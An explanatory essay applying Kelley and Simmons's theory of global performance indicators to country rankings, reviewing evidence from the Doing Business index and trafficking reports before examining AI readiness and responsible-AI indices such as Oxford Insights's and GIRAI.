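# Kelley and Simmons's theory of global performance indicators, applied to AI indices and rankings

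## How public ratings are said to put pressure on governments

A global performance indicator (GPI) is a named rating or ranking of countries that an organisation publishes regularly in the hope of changing what governments do. Examples include Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, Freedom House's Freedom in the World scores and the US State Department's yearly grading of countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Many indices include both a rating, which gives each country a score or grade on a scale, and a ranking, which puts the countries in order, so that one can rise only if another falls.

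Many organisations that publish global performance indicators (GPIs), such as Transparency International, cannot force a government to do anything, yet governments pay attention to their ratings. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons set out to explain why. In *Introduction*, the essay that opens a symposium in the journal *International Organization*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argued that GPIs influence governments by framing issues, by extending the authority of their makers and, above all, by repeatedly comparing countries, which makes governments worry about their own and their country's reputation. Their book *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons 2020), which grew out of the symposium, applied the argument to business regulation, terrorism, education and foreign aid.

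Their article *Governance by Other Means* (2020) ties the theory to the political scientist Michael Zürn's observation that states and civil society groups resist international bodies that try to regulate them. Rankings can avoid that resistance because they look like information, and people accept information and competition more readily than directives from an international organisation.

The theory is about how governments react to an index. This is separate from whether the index measures what it is named for and whether the reaction does any good. A government can respond energetically to a badly built index and ignore an excellent one.

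### What counts as a GPI

The definition starts from *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), by the lawyers Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The paper describes an indicator as a "named collection of rank-ordered data" that purports to represent how different units have performed or will perform. The name is part of what makes the data an indicator. A census table that counts children, people of 15 to 64 and people of 65 and over is only data. It becomes an indicator when someone adds the youngest and oldest groups together, divides by the middle one, calls the result a "dependency ratio" and calculates it for many countries.

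That definition is broad, so Kelley and Simmons narrowed it with five criteria: a GPI is public, regular, purposive, aimed at state-level outcomes, and comparative. The first criterion excludes risk scores that consultancies sell privately to clients, because a government is not embarrassed by a score that its voters and peers never see. The second excludes one-off studies, however damning. Purpose is the most demanding criterion. The makers must want to change policy and must have some idea of what good performance would be, which excludes raw statistics on trade or population. It also excludes ratings that exist only to help investors price a risk, even if finance ministries worry about them. The focus on state-level outcomes excludes league tables of universities, hospitals or companies, including the newer ones that grade AI companies on safety. A report that covers only one country is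 excluded because it is not comparative.

Beaumont and Towns (2021) write in *The Rankings Game* that rankings, ratings and indicators of state performance have multiplied almost exponentially since the 1990s. They cite a University of Warwick database that held 304 of these measures in April 2019. Intergovernmental organisations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), private firms and even states produce them.

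Cheaper computing and better national statistics at least partly explain why ratings spread when they did, according to Davis and colleagues. By the early 2000s, the developers of an indicator on the right to health could assemble 72 measures for 194 countries from the internet. Demand also grew, as aid agencies and human rights bodies had more decisions to make and more reports to read. Western organisations produce almost all of the rankings and base them on Western norms, as Beaumont and Towns note, so a small part of the world sets the standards for grading everybody else.

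### From a score to a change of policy

The makers of an index first pick an issue, name it and decide which facts to count. In doing so, they frame the issue by suggesting to an audience what the problem is and who ought to fix it. A corruption index that scores countries one at a time presents corruption as a failing of particular states. The political scientist Mlada Bukovansky, whose work Beaumont and Towns discuss, objected that this hides the part Western firms play in corrupt deals.

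A frame persuades only people who trust its author, so the authority of an index's maker matters. Finance ministries take a World Bank report seriously before reading it because of who published it. A successful index also raises the standing of the organisation behind it. Davis and colleagues observe that Freedom House and Transparency International owe their prominence primarily to their indicators. Trust in an index also seems to grow firmer with age. Davis and colleagues examined how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* covered four well-known indices, comparing each one's first year with 2004 and 2009. Early on, journalists debated the index itself. After a few years they presented its scores largely as facts about a country and said almost nothing about where the data came from. Three publications make a small sample, but the finding suggests that an index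 can stay influential without having to keep showing that its scores deserve trust.

A GPI differs from an ordinary critical report because it compares countries repeatedly. A government can dispute a paragraph about its courts more easily than a ranking of 94th, at least in terms that a newspaper will print. The ranking puts at stake the country's reputation, meaning what others believe about how it behaves, and its status, meaning its standing among its peers. A middling score hurts more when neighbouring countries have better ones. Because the makers will publish again, ministers cannot simply wait for the story to pass. Kelley's earlier book, *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), calls this "continuous accountability", a phrase that Beaumont and Towns quote.

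Most of the pressure comes from people other than the rater. In Kelley and Simmons's account, it reaches a government through domestic politics, officials' professional pride and outsiders. At home, opposition parties and campaigners cite a bad score and journalists report it, so ministers have to answer for it. Officials' pride is at stake because a rank may reflect on the competence of one minister or department, and the official responsible will meet counterparts from higher-ranked countries at the next international conference. The outsiders are investors, donors, other governments and sometimes private citizens. Davis and colleagues imagine a Toronto resident who learns that Costa Rica scores badly on trafficking (the State Department moved it down to a watch list in 2011) and takes her holiday somewhere else. Enough such decisions would reduce Costa Rica's tourism revenue.

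Pressure from outsiders can be financial as well as social. In 2009, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, required countries to score above the median on at least three of six economic indicators to qualify for its funds. Two of the six used data from the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. A government that reforms under such a rule may care about its reputation, or it may just want the grant. Kelley and Simmons treat influence through donors and markets as part of an index's power. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to distinguish from the older view that states respond to material incentives.

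The government may then reform, change only the items that the index counts (known as gaming), attack the method, refuse to supply data, or back a rival index with more favorable criteria. The index's makers assess it again, the audience sees whether the score has moved, and the pressure starts again. The definition requires regular publication because of this cycle. Without a next edition, a government would get no credit for improving and face no further pressure if it didn't.

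### Where the pressure should give out

Kelley and Simmons expect indices to work better in some countries than in others. Domestic political pressure depends on institutions such as a press that can report a bad score and an opposition that can use it against the government. Where the public rejects the standard behind an index, a low grade does a government little harm, and defying the rater may even be popular. Other governments accept the standard but lack the staff or money to meet it.

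The rater also has to matter to the government, either because the government respects its judgement or because the investors and donors it depends on do. Finally, according to the theory, indicators should be actionable, meaning that the government can change them quickly by its own decision. A ministry can cut a registration fee before the next edition comes out, but it can do little about life expectancy in that time. However, the things governments can change fastest are often not closely related to what the index is supposed to measure, so a rater who designs an index to get a quick reaction may learn very little from that reaction.

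Several of these conditions would probably fail at once in military policy. A government that believes its security is at stake cares less about the good opinion of others, and a rater who expects no response has little reason to spend money on an index. States disagree about what good military performance is, since a country can see its neighbour's prudent defence as a threat, and few governments would change their forces because a foreign NGO gave them a poor mark. Secrecy would also make it harder to collect the data that a ranking needs.

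If raters tend to choose fields where governments are inclined to give way, the record of existing GPIs will overstate the prospects of a new one in a field where governments see vital interests. The 2020 volume covers such doubts in a part headed "Skeptical Voices", with chapters on the limits of indicators' influence and on the Millennium Development Goals in education.

### Power over what counts as good

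Davis, Kingsbury and Merry argue that an index can govern people without embarrassing them, through the knowledge it creates. They call their approach a "power-knowledge framework" in *The Quiet Power of Indicators* (Merry, Davis and Kingsbury 2015). The term goes back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that what a society accepts as knowledge depends on who has power in it, and vice versa. Davis and colleagues give the example of intelligence tests, which came to define the thing they were supposed to measure. An index of the rule of law may likewise define the rule of law for officials, even those who feel no shame about their score.

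Davis and colleagues describe how junior staff in an organisation collect untidy information, and their superiors combine it, fill gaps and pass the result upwards. Doubts are lost at each step, so the decision-maker at the top sees a number that looks more certain than the evidence behind it. Sociologists call this "uncertainty absorption". Users also lose sight of the theory of a good society that an indicator's makers relied on when they chose what to reward. Davis and colleagues therefore count these makers among those who govern the world. Contesting the makers' decisions takes statistical skill, which shifts influence towards technical experts, or a great deal of political pressure. Trade unions, the International Labour Organization and members of the US Congress had to campaign before the World Bank agreed in 2009 to stop using its indicator on employment rules in decisions about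 aid.

Kelley and Simmons respond to this criticism more by adopting it than by rebutting it. In the closing chapter of their book, *Global Performance Indicators* (2020), they use Merry's phrase "knowledge effects" for the ability to influence what people regard as legitimate or best practice, and they accept that GPIs contain worldviews. Merry in turn endorsed the book for its "impressive empirical evidence" that indicators matter. The two accounts still differ in how easily they can be tested. In the reputational theory, a government already knows that it wants a good reputation, and researchers can check whether its behavior changes after someone publishes a score. A slow change in what officials take for granted can't be dated in this way, and Davis and colleagues call the support from their case studies preliminary. They may be right about the deepest effects of indicators without being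 able to say how large those effects are.

Scholars also disagree about whether indices take politics out of an issue. The common view is that they do, but Beaumont and Sending's *Governance by indicators and the re-politicisation of expertise* describes how indicators can make expertise political again. The fight over the employment indicator fits both descriptions. The Bank's experts had made a contested judgement look technical, and the indicator's use in aid decisions then drew them into an open political quarrel.

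### Who keeps a ranking going

Paul Beaumont, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, and Ann Towns, of the University of Gothenburg, ask why rankings survive even though specialists know that the data are poor. Beaumont and Towns have no doubt that some indices influence states, and they credit Kelley and Simmons with showing how. But they object that the theory mainly describes the effect of raters on governments. Its cycle of reassessment explains how a rater goes on influencing countries, but not what those countries do to sustain the rater.

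To fill the gap, they extend Kelley's image of the scorecard to a sport. The makers of an index are the referees, and the state agencies that respond to it are the players. Consultants are the coaches, who sell advice on how to rise in the rankings, and the press, political parties and the public are the audience. Each group depends on the others. Consultants have good reason to promote the rankings, and an index maker that also sells advice can profit from the problems its scorecard reveals.

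One case is the nation-brand ranking, which compares how attractive countries look to people abroad. Profit-seeking consultancies created all of these rankings. Governments pay nothing for the published headline results, but they pay for the detailed data and advice. One firm dropped its index after three editions because customers in Singapore and Australia did not bring in enough to justify its cost of $100,000 a year. The best-known ranking, the Anholt Nation Brands Index, has lasted. In its 2014 report for Norway, the analysts lamented that the country's reputation for warmth had "backslid in India", a fall of 0.1 percent over six years.

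Denmark adopted a branding plan in 2007, after the international crisis over cartoons of Muhammad, and gave it 120 million dollars. Officials set up a foundation, an advisory board and a task force. The researchers Henrik Merkelsen and Rasmus Rasmussen, whom Beaumont and Towns quote, noticed that any result could justify more activity, either to improve a low rank or to keep a high one. The government ended the central programme in 2012 after a scathing outside evaluation. Sweden's programme continued, and the agency in charge held yearly press conferences on the index, which Swedish newspapers reported with little criticism.

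Much of this is compatible with the reputational theory, which already includes a role for journalists, investors and ambitious ministries and was never meant to explain how raters fund themselves. The case also favors the argument it is used to support. It is offered as an illustration rather than a test, and firms that sell branding advice have an unusually direct interest in making governments anxious. It is doubtful that a nation-brand table qualifies as a GPI, because its makers want clients at least as much as they want policy change.

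But the Danish case reveals a problem with testing the theory. After a poor score, a government may set up a unit, hire advisers and announce a plan because its officials felt ashamed, or because they saw a chance to enlarge their budget. Comparing policy before and after the score's publication would detect the reaction in either case, but only evidence from inside the ministry can show the motive.

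## Evidence that rankings change what governments do

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index is the fullest test of whether governments react to a ranking. From 2006 the Bank ranked countries by how quickly and cheaply a small or medium-sized firm could deal with the state. The index covered ten areas, including registering a company, getting a building permit, paying taxes and enforcing a contract. Its designers assumed that firms do better under fewer, cheaper and simpler rules. They also wanted governments to compete, and World Bank staff explained in 2005 that they favoured a single rank because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

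In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested the reputational theory using the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. It was by far the most prominent of eight business-climate indices, with about 65 percent of their online media mentions between 2010 and 2017. In 51 English-language news stories from 2016, they found senior officials from 26 countries discussing the index, and in half of those countries an official had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Vladimir Putin had decreed in 2012 that Russia should rise from 120th to 20th by 2018. These stories show that some governments took the ranking seriously, but not how many ignored it, because the search covered only officials who mentioned the index.

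More than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such a committee made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in countries without one. The countries with committees rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. They also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55, as one would expect if the committees chose reforms for their effect on the score.

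A government that is keen to deregulate is more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the extra reforms. The two groups of countries were similar in income, growth, type of government and initial rank, but none of these measures how much a government wanted reform. Doshi and colleagues also had only a list of committees that existed in 2015, without their start dates, so some of the reforms may predate the committees. The larger gain per reform is harder to explain by enthusiasm for reform alone, so it is the better evidence that governments were aiming at the ranking.

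### Before and after the first full ranking

If publishing a ranking puts pressure on governments, reform should have sped up after 2006. Doshi and colleagues looked at four requirements for starting a business in 134 countries: the minimum capital a founder must pay in, the cost, the number of procedures and the number of days. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for national income, growth, level of democracy, World Bank loans and the previous year's figure for the same requirement. The loans matter because a government might want to please the Bank as a lender.

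They ran the model twice, adding a time trend the second time in case the requirements were already falling steadily. The table shows their estimates as approximate percentage changes from 2006 onwards.

| Requirement | Without a time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | 10% lower (significant at the 10 percent level) | No change |
| Cost | 11% lower (1 percent level) | 5% lower (10 percent level) |
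| Procedures | 3.5% lower (1 percent level) | 2% lower (10 percent level) |
| Days | 8% lower (1 percent level) | 3% lower (not significant) |

Adding the time trend removes much of the apparent effect. Only cost and procedures still show a drop, and only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the 5 percent standard usual in social science. The remaining effects are also small. In a country that requires ten procedures, a 2 percent cut amounts to a fifth of one procedure. The cut could grow over time because each year's figure depends heavily on the previous year's. If the estimate is right and the effect persists, the model implies roughly 9 percent fewer procedures in the long run. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest.

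The test may understate the ranking's effect because the Bank introduced the ranking gradually. It put the first data online in 2002, issued a report on 145 countries in 2004 and listed the best and worst performers in 2005, so governments may have felt some pressure before the full ranking appeared. But the test could also overstate the effect. The Bank ranked every country at once, which left no unranked group for comparison, and anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 would appear in the model as an effect of the ranking.

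India provides some of the evidence from inside government that these averages lack. Narendra Modi blamed the ruling party for the country's poor rank while campaigning to become prime minister. In office, he set a target of moving India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that matched the index's components almost exactly. The government cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to one and created a similar ranking of India's states. Officials also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. When India rose 30 places to 100th, Modi gave a speech about it, and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that Modi should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

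Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but the index seems to have influenced which reforms he chose. His speeches are weak evidence of motive, since politicians have many reasons to praise their own policies. However, the match between the proposals and the index is hard to explain unless officials were working from the Bank's list.

### An experiment with investors

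Governments often say that a better rank will attract foreign investment. According to the World Bank's *Does Doing Business matter for foreign direct investment?*, nearly 2,000 international press articles in about a year linked the Doing Business index to foreign investment, although the Bank had not explicitly designed the index's method with such investment in mind. Devpolicy's *The World Bank Doing Business Rankings* reports that better-ranked countries receive more foreign investment on average, but the relationship is not significant among developing countries alone.

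Even a strong correlation would not show that investors respond to the ranking. Suppose a country cuts the time it takes to register a company from 40 days to five, its rank improves, and more foreign firms arrive. The firms may have noticed the new rank, or they may have been attracted by the faster registration and would have come even if the Bank had never published a ranking. Researchers cannot easily separate these explanations with national statistics, because the Bank calculates the rank from the same conditions that might attract the firms.

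Doshi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which only the rank varied. They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, about three-quarters of them portfolio managers and all with more than five years' experience. Each read about an unnamed emerging economy with 7 percent growth, 6 percent inflation, 10 percent unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group learned nothing about the economy's rank, another read that it ranked 30th, and the rest read that it ranked 130th. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

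Participants who saw a rank of 30 gave answers about 1.1 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130. The gap hardly changed when the researchers controlled for participants' jobs, experience, investment strategies and guesses about where the country was. Everyone had the same economic facts, so the rank itself must have affected the answers.

Comparison with the group shown no rank suggests that a bad rank puts investors off more than a good one attracts them. A rank of 130 lowered the average answer by almost a full point, while a rank of 30 raised it by only 0.15, a difference that could easily be chance. Governments near the bottom of a ranking may therefore have more to lose from it than those near the top have to gain, which would help to explain why ministers worry about bad scores.

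The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it first looks. After the same adjustments for participants' backgrounds, the loss from a rank of 130 shrinks to about 0.6 points, and its p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the rank made no difference) rises to 0.096. The accepted manuscript describes this result as significant at the 1 percent level in all four statistical tests, but its own table contradicts this. The adjustments also increase the estimated gain from a rank of 30 to 0.4 points, so the two effects are no longer very different in size. With only 150 people in three groups, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from a good rank. Without the adjustments, the results for the good rank are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of nearly 0.9.

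The participants had no money at stake and only a handful of facts, so one more fact could influence them more than it would in a real decision. When asked what return they would want on the investment, they gave widely varying answers that did not differ significantly between the groups. On the other hand, portfolio managers buy shares in firms that already operate in a country, so they have less reason to care about permits than a company planning to build a factory. The abstract of *The Power of Ranking* limits its claim about investor sentiment to what happened "within the experiment". The experiment makes a minister's worry about a bad rank plausible, but it does not show that the rank reduces investment in a country.

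In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues tested the domestic side of the theory. They told all the Indian participants that India ranked 130th, but varied what they said about China's rank. People who read that China ranked high attached more importance to India's position and gave higher priority to improving the business climate.

### Ratings of trafficking, aid and education

The State Department's annual report on human trafficking, first published in 2001, groups countries into tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), instead of ranking them one by one. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied whether the report led countries to make all forms of trafficking a crime. Fewer than 10 percent of countries had done so when the report began, and about 70 percent had roughly a decade later.

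Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to estimate how likely a country that had not criminalized human trafficking was to do so in a given year. Countries included in the U.S. Trafficking in Persons Report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as countries outside it. Harsh ratings were most strongly associated with criminalization. In one model, countries on the watch list were about five times as likely to criminalize trafficking as countries outside the report, and those in Tier 3 were about seven times as likely. A first demotion to the watch list or below roughly doubled the likelihood by the third year, which fits the time it takes to draft and pass a law.

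The main difficulty with these figures is that the State Department did not choose countries at random. In the early years it covered only those where it had reliable evidence of a significant problem, defined as more than 100 cases. Such countries might have legislated anyway as their own police, campaigners and journalists learned about trafficking. Kelley and Simmons found no sign that the department favoured countries that were about to act, and their main results held when they left out the first four years or all members of the European Union. They still say their statistics cannot establish causation definitively.

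Tier 1 countries were 3.4 times as likely to legislate as countries outside the report, while Tier 2 countries were only 1.9 times as likely, which does not fit the theory well. Kelley and Simmons suggest that the best-rated governments wanted to protect their status, but these governments may already have been more willing to act.

The rater in this case was the United States, a superpower whose law linked the ratings to foreign aid from 2004, although the government rarely imposed sanctions. Kelley and Simmons found that aid alone had little effect on legislation and that the report mattered even for countries that received no aid. Still, few organisations that publish indices have embassies around the world to gather information and follow up on a bad grade.

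The Aid Transparency Index is a better guide to what a small organisation can do. Publish What You Fund, a British NGO, uses it to grade aid donors on how much they disclose about their spending. The 2020 edition covered 47 donors and 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise*). Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, compared donors' openness before and after they entered the index and interviewed people who work in aid. According to a summary in Publish What You Fund's *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, they conducted 465 interviews in seven countries.

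They concluded that the index had considerable influence over donors, mainly through professional norms and peer pressure in the aid sector. Donors respected it because the NGO was independent and worked with them and outside reviewers on the ratings. But some agencies responded far more than others. The subject also helped the NGO, since most donors already accepted that they should be open, and an agency can publish a spreadsheet without a new law. The result shows that a rater can have influence without money or legal authority when its targets share its standard and can meet it easily.

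Governments can also respond to a measure by neglecting what it leaves out. In *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (2019), James Bisbee, James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland examined the United Nations' goal of primary schooling for every child, which had no comparable goal for secondary schools alongside it. They found that governments shifted their efforts towards primary education at the expense of secondary education, especially where rulers were neither democratic nor open about their performance. This differs from gaming because more children did go to primary school, but an index that recorded only primary schooling would not show the harm to secondary education.

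### The end of Doing Business

Doing Business mostly measured laws. In *Bad science*, Broome, Homolar and Kranke (2017) explain that the Bank sent questionnaires to more than 12,500 legal experts and business consultants, whose answers described the formal rules. Broome and colleagues argue that the index lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure what it was supposed to measure. One of their examples is the employment indicator that trade unions had opposed, which gave countries higher scores for making dismissal easier. The Bank left labour rules out of the ranking from 2011.

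A 2011 paper by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, which Doshi and colleagues discuss, compared the index with the Bank's own surveys of firms. It found that the formal rules were a poor guide to what firms experienced. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. A government could therefore climb the ranking by rewriting a rule that officials had never followed.

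Critics accused Georgia of gaming the index after it announced a plan to rise from 100th place to the top 20 in two years. Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it in the countries they studied. But they counted reforms using the Bank's own descriptions, which mostly record changes to the rules. A researcher would have to check what happened to firms afterwards to tell real improvements from changes on paper.

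A country's rank could also move when its laws did not. In 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile for changes in method that had repeatedly pushed its rank down under a socialist president and up under her conservative successor. Researchers at the Center for Global Development recalculated the rankings for 2006 to 2018 with a consistent method and set of countries. They attributed Chile's swings to the changes in method and found almost no change in its laws or policies. Romer hinted at a political motive, but such swings can occur without one, because many countries may have similar scores.

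In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after discovering irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in 2021 that staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers. Without the changes, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

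The evidence that governments reacted to the index stands despite the scandal, which damaged trust in the Bank as a rater, and the earlier criticism, which had already cast doubt on what the index measured. Modi's officials planned around the published rank, whether or not it reflected the experience of Indian firms, and the before-and-after test uses data from years before the editions that the Bank found irregular. China's government had cared enough about its position to press for changes to the index years earlier. A review panel recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the rankings, but the Bank kept them because it believed they worked.

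Business Ready, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank now surveys firms as well as experts, so it can compare the rules with what happens in practice. The report assesses public services alongside regulation, and it covers labour again, considering workers' interests as well as employers' costs. It scores countries in separate areas but doesn't rank them overall, which makes it harder for a head of state to promise a place in the top 30.

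## Indices that rank countries on AI

The World Bank no longer ranks countries on their business rules, but governments can now compete in several AI rankings. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indices. Some measure countries' capacity to develop and use AI, and others measure how well countries govern it. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, mainly measures capacity. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, covers governance and human rights.

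Oxford Insights's index and GIRAI both meet the five criteria for a global performance indicator (GPI). Anyone can read them online, and both compare and rank countries. Oxford Insights has published eight editions and the Global Center on AI Governance two, so GIRAI has only just begun to qualify as regular. Both also aim to change policy. Oxford Insights wants governments to use its framework for recommendations, and the Global Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes GIRAI as a "research and advocacy initiative".

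Stanford University's AI Index is harder to classify. Its ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), is a public report on subjects from technical performance to public opinion. It mainly gathers data and does not grade governments, so it fails Kelley and Simmons's test of purpose. Stanford's separate online Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries and comes closer to a GPI. But much of what it counts, such as research papers and notable AI models, describes a country's AI sector more than its government's policy. The report could still influence governments in the way Davis and colleagues describe, by shaping what officials regard as progress in AI.

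### How Oxford Insights measures readiness

Until 2024, Oxford Insights assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, it chose a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" In the report, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) answer it for 195 countries using 69 indicators, which they group into 14 dimensions and then six pillars.

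The pillars are based on a theory of how AI policy benefits the public. A government with the capacity to make AI policy sets rules (governance) and secures computing power and data (infrastructure). Both help public bodies adopt AI and help companies develop and spread it. The last pillar, resilience, covers how well the government manages AI's risks to jobs, society and security. The indicators combine evidence about AI policy with broader economic and digital measures. Fifteen researchers worked on the 2025 edition, and Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for the next one.

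The published scores show how much each pillar counts. The weights below reproduce the totals of ten countries, including the United States, France and Brazil, to within 0.01 points. They give Egypt a total of 59.1.

| Pillar | Weight | Egypt's score | Points added to Egypt's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 47.71 | 11.93 |
| Governance | 15% | 67.50 | 10.13 |
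| Public sector adoption | 15% | 60.07 | 9.01 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 47.68 | 11.92 |
| Resilience | 10% | 61.14 | 6.11 |

Half of the total depends on infrastructure and on the development and diffusion of AI, which no government can transform before the next edition.

### Egypt's fourteen places

When the 2025 edition first came out in December, Egypt's communications ministry announced that the country had risen from 65th to 51st and now ranked first in Africa. According to Egypt Today's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, the minister, Amr Talaat, said this reflected the success of Egypt's efforts to use AI to serve society. Egypt's score had risen from 55.6 to 57.5.

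Those two scores measure readiness differently. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars. All the indicators had equal weight, according to *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. The 2025 edition had 69 indicators, six pillars, unequal weights and a new question. A 57.5 in 2025 could therefore mean more or less readiness than a 55.6 in 2024.

The choice of weights alone can change Egypt's rank substantially. If the six pillars of the 2025 edition had equal weight, Egypt would score 64.0 and rank 44th. The number of countries also grew from 188 to 195, but this did not affect Egypt's rank because all seven new countries placed below it.

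In January 2026 Oxford Insights replaced the December report because it contained "incorrect scores and rankings". The correction raised Egypt's score by about 1.6 points from the one its ministry had celebrated, but lowered its rank to 52nd. That change in score was almost as large as the change over the whole year. The Philippines was 49th when *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported its rise, and the correction lifted it to 43rd. Taiwan dropped from 26th to 31st.

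Egypt may well have become more ready for AI. It released an updated AI strategy in 2025, five years after its first. To find out how much of the rise came from reform, a researcher would have to score both years with the same method, as the Center for Global Development did for Doing Business.

### What a perfect score for policy rewards

The policy capacity pillar covers whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, assigns resources to it and takes part in international cooperation. These indicators are actionable, since a cabinet can approve a strategy or sign an agreement within months. Egypt, Serbia, Australia and the United Kingdom each scored 100 on the pillar, while the United States, which ranked first overall, scored 92.5.

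The four countries with perfect scores have very different AI sectors. The United Kingdom scored 68 for development and diffusion, and Serbia scored 36. Switzerland scored only 39 for policy capacity but came 26th overall because it did well on infrastructure, governance and its AI sector.

Policy capacity makes up only a tenth of the total score, but it can matter a lot because many countries have similar totals. If Egypt had scored 50 for policy capacity and kept its other scores, it would have ranked 64th in 2024 instead of 65th.

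Governments have noticed that publishing a national AI strategy can raise their ranking. When Vietnam rose 14 places in an earlier edition, an official at its science ministry said this was because the country had published one, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*. Iida and colleagues likewise write that Jamaica, which rose from 122nd to 99th, strengthened its readiness by publishing a strategy.

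A strategy may be a real first step rather than an attempt to game the index, since ministries usually need a plan before they can spend money on AI. But Iida and colleagues also find that many places still lack dedicated funding, and a strategy without a budget can raise a country's score well before it changes any public service.

### An index of rights

The Global Center released the second edition of GIRAI, which covers 135 countries, in July 2026. The Center's researchers based its indicators on international commitments such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and digital rights groups checked the framework. The Center then hired an expert in each country to collect evidence of what happened between November 2023 and September 2025.

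GIRAI's three pillars are AI policy, civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. Its indicators also fall into five dimensions: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

The second edition distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out, a difference that a perfect policy score can hide. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent in the Global South. Most of the newer rules are also voluntary. In the Global South, 78 percent of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. The average country scored about 35 out of 100.

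Governments did worst on their own use of AI. Only 18 percent of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and the researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. These indicators are actionable too, since a lack of computing power hardly prevents a government from disclosing its systems, but governments are less willing to make the changes that would improve their scores.

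### The same countries in two rankings

A country's standing depends heavily on which index one consults.

| Country | Oxford Insights rank (of 195) | GIRAI score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 53.3 |
| France | 2 | 70.3 |
| Singapore | 7 | 45.2 |
| China | 8 | 43.6 |
| Norway | 10 | 74.7 |
| Brazil | 22 | 63.3 |
| Italy | 25 | 72.7 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 45.9 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 119 | 51.6 |

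Norway leads GIRAI and Italy comes second. Nigeria, in 38th place, is ahead of Singapore and China. Much of this ranking is reasonable, because a state can be very good at using AI and poor at protecting people from it.

Some gaps are harder to explain this way. Oxford Insights defines its governance pillar partly as protecting people's rights, and on that pillar China scored 91, more than the United States. Kyrgyzstan scored only 31 for governance and 16 for policy capacity, yet GIRAI places it second in Asia. Both teams assessed AI policy, so at least one is probably missing something, or they give very different weight to the same laws.

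The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, judges countries' AI policies against democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers 80 countries and places Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The AGILE Index covers up to 40 countries and assesses their level of AI development and the tools and effectiveness of their governance.

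In *Are we ready for AI?* (2025), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati measured how closely such indices agree. The average correlation among five of them was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adding AGILE and the first edition of GIRAI lowered the average to 0.33. GIRAI's correlation with Stanford's country tool was negative, at −0.44.

Indices that measure different things should give different results, so low agreement does not prove that an index is bad. One of the five, from the OECD, covers digital policy in general. The indices from Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, which both look closely at institutions, had a correlation of 0.93. It is more worrying that six indices' scores for innovation and research were only moderately correlated, at an average of 0.58, even though they were meant to measure much the same thing.

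Levy Yeyati also argues that the indices favour countries that produce documents in English, file patents and publish formal strategies, and that they overlook useful work elsewhere. Latin American and Caribbean countries scored about nine points lower on the Oxford Insights index than other countries of similar income. His regression cannot show whether the index undervalues the region or the region is behind, and he accepts that better measurement would not remove the gap entirely. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) makes a similar complaint about how global assessments portray African countries.

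Iida and colleagues, writing for Oxford Insights, concede that China's rank probably understates its abilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. They also accept that countries can reach readiness in different ways, such as by using voluntary codes instead of laws, and they plan to refine the method in 2026.

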